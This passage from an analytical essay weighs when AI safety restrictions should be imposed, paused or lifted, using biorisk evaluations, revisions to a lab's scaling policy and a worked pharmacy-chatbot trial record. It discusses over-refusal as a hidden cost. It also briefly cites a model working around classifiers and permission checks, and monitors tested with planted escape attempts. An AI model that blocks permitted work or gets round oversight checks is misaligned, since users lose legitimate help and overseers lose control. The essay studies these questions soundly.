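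Deciding when to end a pause is harder. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Nobody else can check that condition, and the people who have to feel confident are under pressure to resume. A team could instead require a new monitor to catch at least 95 of 100 planted escape attempts, and an outside group to find no way out of the test environment in two weeks. Anthropic already publishes one number that could serve as part of such a condition. It found its newest model working around classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. (In ten million responses, that could still be up to 1,000 cases.)

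Some pauses also have a drawback that is easy to miss, because they stop the work that produces evidence. Anthropic learned less about what its models could do while its external hacking tests were on hold.

### Rules for dangers that nobody can rule out

A team may restrict a model without believing that it is probably dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had designed them for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, but didn't claim that it did.

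Writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the evidence in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Most of the published tests were multiple-choice or short-answer questions on which models already beat experts. Ho and Berg point out that a model that does badly on such tests probably adds little danger, but a good score may mean either that the model can help a would-be attacker or only that it is good at tests. The company's own trials were also hard to interpret. In one, the danger threshold was five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which put the threshold at 125%, and Ho and Berg couldn't tell whether the scale went that high.

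They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that amateurs could build a weapon with a chatbot's help, but that the precaution was still largely justified. Both can be true under the decision rule. Suppose the safeguards cost $20 million a year and would avert $100 billion of harm if an attack would otherwise happen. They are worth the cost if the annual probability of such an attack exceeds 1 in 5,000. Evidence that leaves a 1% risk plausible is weak evidence of danger, but it is more than enough to justify the safeguards.

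The same reasoning could justify almost any restriction, since somebody can always imagine a harm large enough. A rule based on it therefore needs a condition for being lifted. If the condition is that the danger must be ruled out, the rule becomes permanent by default once every new model passes the available capability tests, because those tests can then no longer clear any model. Ho and Berg suggest stronger evidence, such as trials in which people do real laboratory work. They warn that these trials could overstate the danger by supplying equipment that an attacker would lack, or understate it by ending long before a determined attacker would give up.

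One such trial has since found no clear benefit for beginners from mid-2025 models, although it couldn't rule out a doubling of their small chance of success. That would be a reason to lower the estimate for those models, but in September 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. By the company's judgement, the 2025 precaution was early rather than mistaken. However, this judgement also rests on tests, not on anything an attacker has done.

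OpenAI went further with its latest image generator. It tested two image models by having them draw pictures containing their reasoning and answers to biology questions. Neither reached the threshold for OpenAI's "High" category, which covers models that could add to severe biological risks, but OpenAI applied the High safeguards anyway, as it had for the previous version. This can be reasonable if it inconveniences few users, and it probably does, since few people need pictures that would trigger a biological-weapons filter. But OpenAI doesn't say how many legitimate images, such as diagrams for a biology class, the filter blocks, or what result would lead it to remove the filter, given that the models are already below the threshold.

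### Learning or lowered standards

When developers relax a rule, they usually say they have learned something, while critics usually say they have lowered their standards. People have interpreted Anthropic's changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, in both ways. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

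A defender can say that *H* in the decision rule has shrunk, because a pause by one company averts only a month of danger if a rival will release an equally capable model a month later. A critic can reply that Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge, and that a promise offers no protection if it lapses once it becomes hard to keep.

One way to choose between the readings is to check whether the developer said in advance what evidence would justify the change. Anthropic partly did. In its October 2024 policy, it said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection and posed a serious risk to the world. But that exception depended on a specific event, whereas the new rule covers any period in which Anthropic isn't clearly ahead.

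A later revision, version 3.3, does worse on the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Before, a model would cross it by significantly helping people who threaten to build such weapons. Now it has to replace the scarce expertise of leading specialists. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi points out that this is strictly harder to reach and criticises Anthropic for calling the change a clarification in its system card when the policy itself calls it a revision. He also doubts that scarce expertise is the only obstacle to making such a weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. That judgement would have been hard to defend under the old wording.

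Anthropic may be right about what limits weapon-makers. But if a company reaches that conclusion only as its models approach the old threshold, outsiders have reason to want the evidence reviewed by someone who isn't trying to release a product.

Naming the evidence beforehand doesn't help if the evidence can't count against the release. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi describes a model that passed all the tests meant to detect a dangerous ability. Anthropic then relied on looser judgements to conclude that the ability was absent. He argues that either the tests were adequate and the model was dangerous, or Anthropic needed better tests. A team can avoid this by asking, when it writes the rule, what it would do if the model passed every test.

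The test should also apply to tightening restrictions, though it can't settle every case, because nobody can name all the relevant evidence in advance. OpenAI's pilot of longer GPT-3 outputs comes closest to passing, since the company tested the restriction and followed the result, but it has not published what result it was looking for.

### How a ban hides the evidence against it

The hot stove effect also applies to rules, because a ban prevents anyone from collecting the evidence that could justify lifting it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argued that people and organisations can appear to dislike risk because of this effect alone. People who overrate an option discover their mistake by continuing to use it, but those who underrate it stop using it and so don't find out that they were wrong.

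Suppose the pharmacy chain lets its chatbot discuss painkillers and plans to ban the topic if a dangerous answer turns up in the first 500 conversations. The true rate is 1 in 1,000, which the chain would accept. The chain still has a 39% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer and banning the topic. If many chains followed the same policy under the same conditions, those that imposed the ban would have seen dangerous answers at about 2.5 times the true rate, on average. The ban would also prevent them from collecting the data needed to correct that estimate.

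The bias remains even if people use the option less instead of abandoning it. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2020) gives an example in which an option's results have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of one. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average is positive and only once more otherwise. If the first two results average +1, the ten further tries bring her expected final average down to 1/6, but if they average −1, the single further try only brings it up to −2/3. Across many learners, the mean of the final averages is −0.14 instead of zero. Learners who use Bayes' rule and allow for the sample size are right on average, but most of them still end up too pessimistic.

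The effect may be stronger for AI products because knowledge goes out of date. Meyer and Zwiebel (2007), in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, study decision-makers who learn more with every opportunity they accept and fall back to a basic level of knowledge whenever they reject one. A company that has blocked a topic for two years is in a similar position, because its knowledge was about a model it no longer uses.

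The remedy is a small, reversible trial. The chain could let the chatbot answer painkiller questions for a random 2% of customers, have pharmacists read every answer the same day, and switch the trial off within the hour if something goes seriously wrong. The sample has to be random, because the selective-labels problem returns if the chain tests only the questions that look safest. The chain should also set the trial's length beforehand and end it early only if the harm is serious, because stopping at the first bad answer would repeat the mistake that led to the ban.

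### When harm can't be undone

Trials of this kind are suitable only if the team can accept a few failures in exchange for what it learns. Wrong answers that a pharmacist corrects are acceptable in this sense, but epidemics are not. By the rule of three, a team that wants to show that a disaster happens in fewer than one in a million uses needs about three million uses without one. If the true rate is exactly one in a million, the team should expect three disasters in that many uses. Testing for a lower rate takes a proportionately longer trial, so if the true rate equals the one being tested, the expected number of disasters is still three.

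Some decisions can't be reversed, however good their first results are. A company can withdraw a chatbot in minutes, but once it has published a model's parameters, copies will remain in use even if it later finds a problem. So it should require stronger evidence of safety before publishing a model than before offering the same model on its own servers.

For such hazards, a team has to learn from substitutes, such as harmless viruses in a laboratory trial or milder failures that share a cause with the severe one. It can also limit who has access. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, which has looser biological safeguards, only to people and organisations it has vetted. The public gets the same underlying model, named Fable 5.1, with stricter safeguards. Vetted access means that false refusals hinder legitimate researchers less, but these researchers' good behaviour is weak evidence of how unvetted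 users would behave.

Refusing to answer can also cause irreversible harm. Somebody who gets no answer about an overdose may die, and no complaint will reach the company. A team that treats refusal as the safe choice whenever a topic involves death has left this harm out of *C*.

### A policy record

A team can keep track of most of these considerations by writing a short record whenever it adopts or changes a rule. For example, the pharmacy chain's filter sends 50,000 questions about doses to pharmacists each year. The pharmacists read the chatbot's draft answers to a random 5,000 of them and found that ten were dangerous. If 1,000 of those drafts concerned children, including eight of the dangerous ones, the filter prevents about 80 dangerous answers a year among 10,000 questions about children and about 20 among 40,000 questions about adults.

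If a pharmacist's answer costs $4 and one dangerous answer in 1,000 leads to a hospital stay, the filter costs $500,000 per stay prevented for children and $8 million for adults. The managers decide that preventing a stay is worth $1 million, so they keep the filter for children and consider lifting it for adults. The adult figure is based on only two dangerous drafts in 4,000, but even at the highest plausible rate of dangerous drafts, the adult filter would cost over $2 million per stay prevented. The assumption that one dangerous answer in 1,000 leads to a hospital stay is weaker. If one in 100 did, the adult filter would cost $800,000 per stay prevented and be worth keeping. The chain therefore starts with a trial in which a pharmacist can still correct mistakes.

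| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | From 1 April to 30 September 2027, the chatbot answers dose questions about adults for a random quarter of customers. Pharmacists answer all others, and all questions about children |
| Reason | For adults, the filter appears to cost about $8 million per hospital stay prevented |
| Safeguard during the trial | A pharmacist reads each answer within ten minutes and phones the customer if it is wrong |
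| Expected effect | About 5,000 answers, of which two or three are dangerous; fewer customers give up waiting |
| Measure | Dangerous answers found by pharmacists; share of customers who leave without an answer, compared with the other three quarters |
| Review date | 15 October 2027. If nobody reviews the trial, the old rule returns |
| Tighten if | Pharmacists find seven or more dangerous answers. After any hospital case linked to an answer, stop the same day and decide within two weeks whether and how to restart |
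| Loosen if | Pharmacists find three or fewer, and fewer customers give up. Then extend the rule to half of customers, with the same checks |
| Otherwise | Continue for another six months |

The chain chose the limits by calculation. If its estimate of one dangerous answer in 2,000 is right, the trial has a 1.4% chance of producing seven or more dangerous answers and a 76% chance of producing three or fewer. If the true rate is four times as high, the chance of three or fewer is about 1%, so the trial is unlikely to clear a chatbot that is much worse than the chain believes. The deadline after a hospital case is meant to keep an emergency stop from becoming a permanent ban that nobody decided on.

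If the chain changes a limit during the trial, it should keep the old limit on record, with the date and reason for the change, so that it can notice the kind of drift that preceded the Challenger accident.
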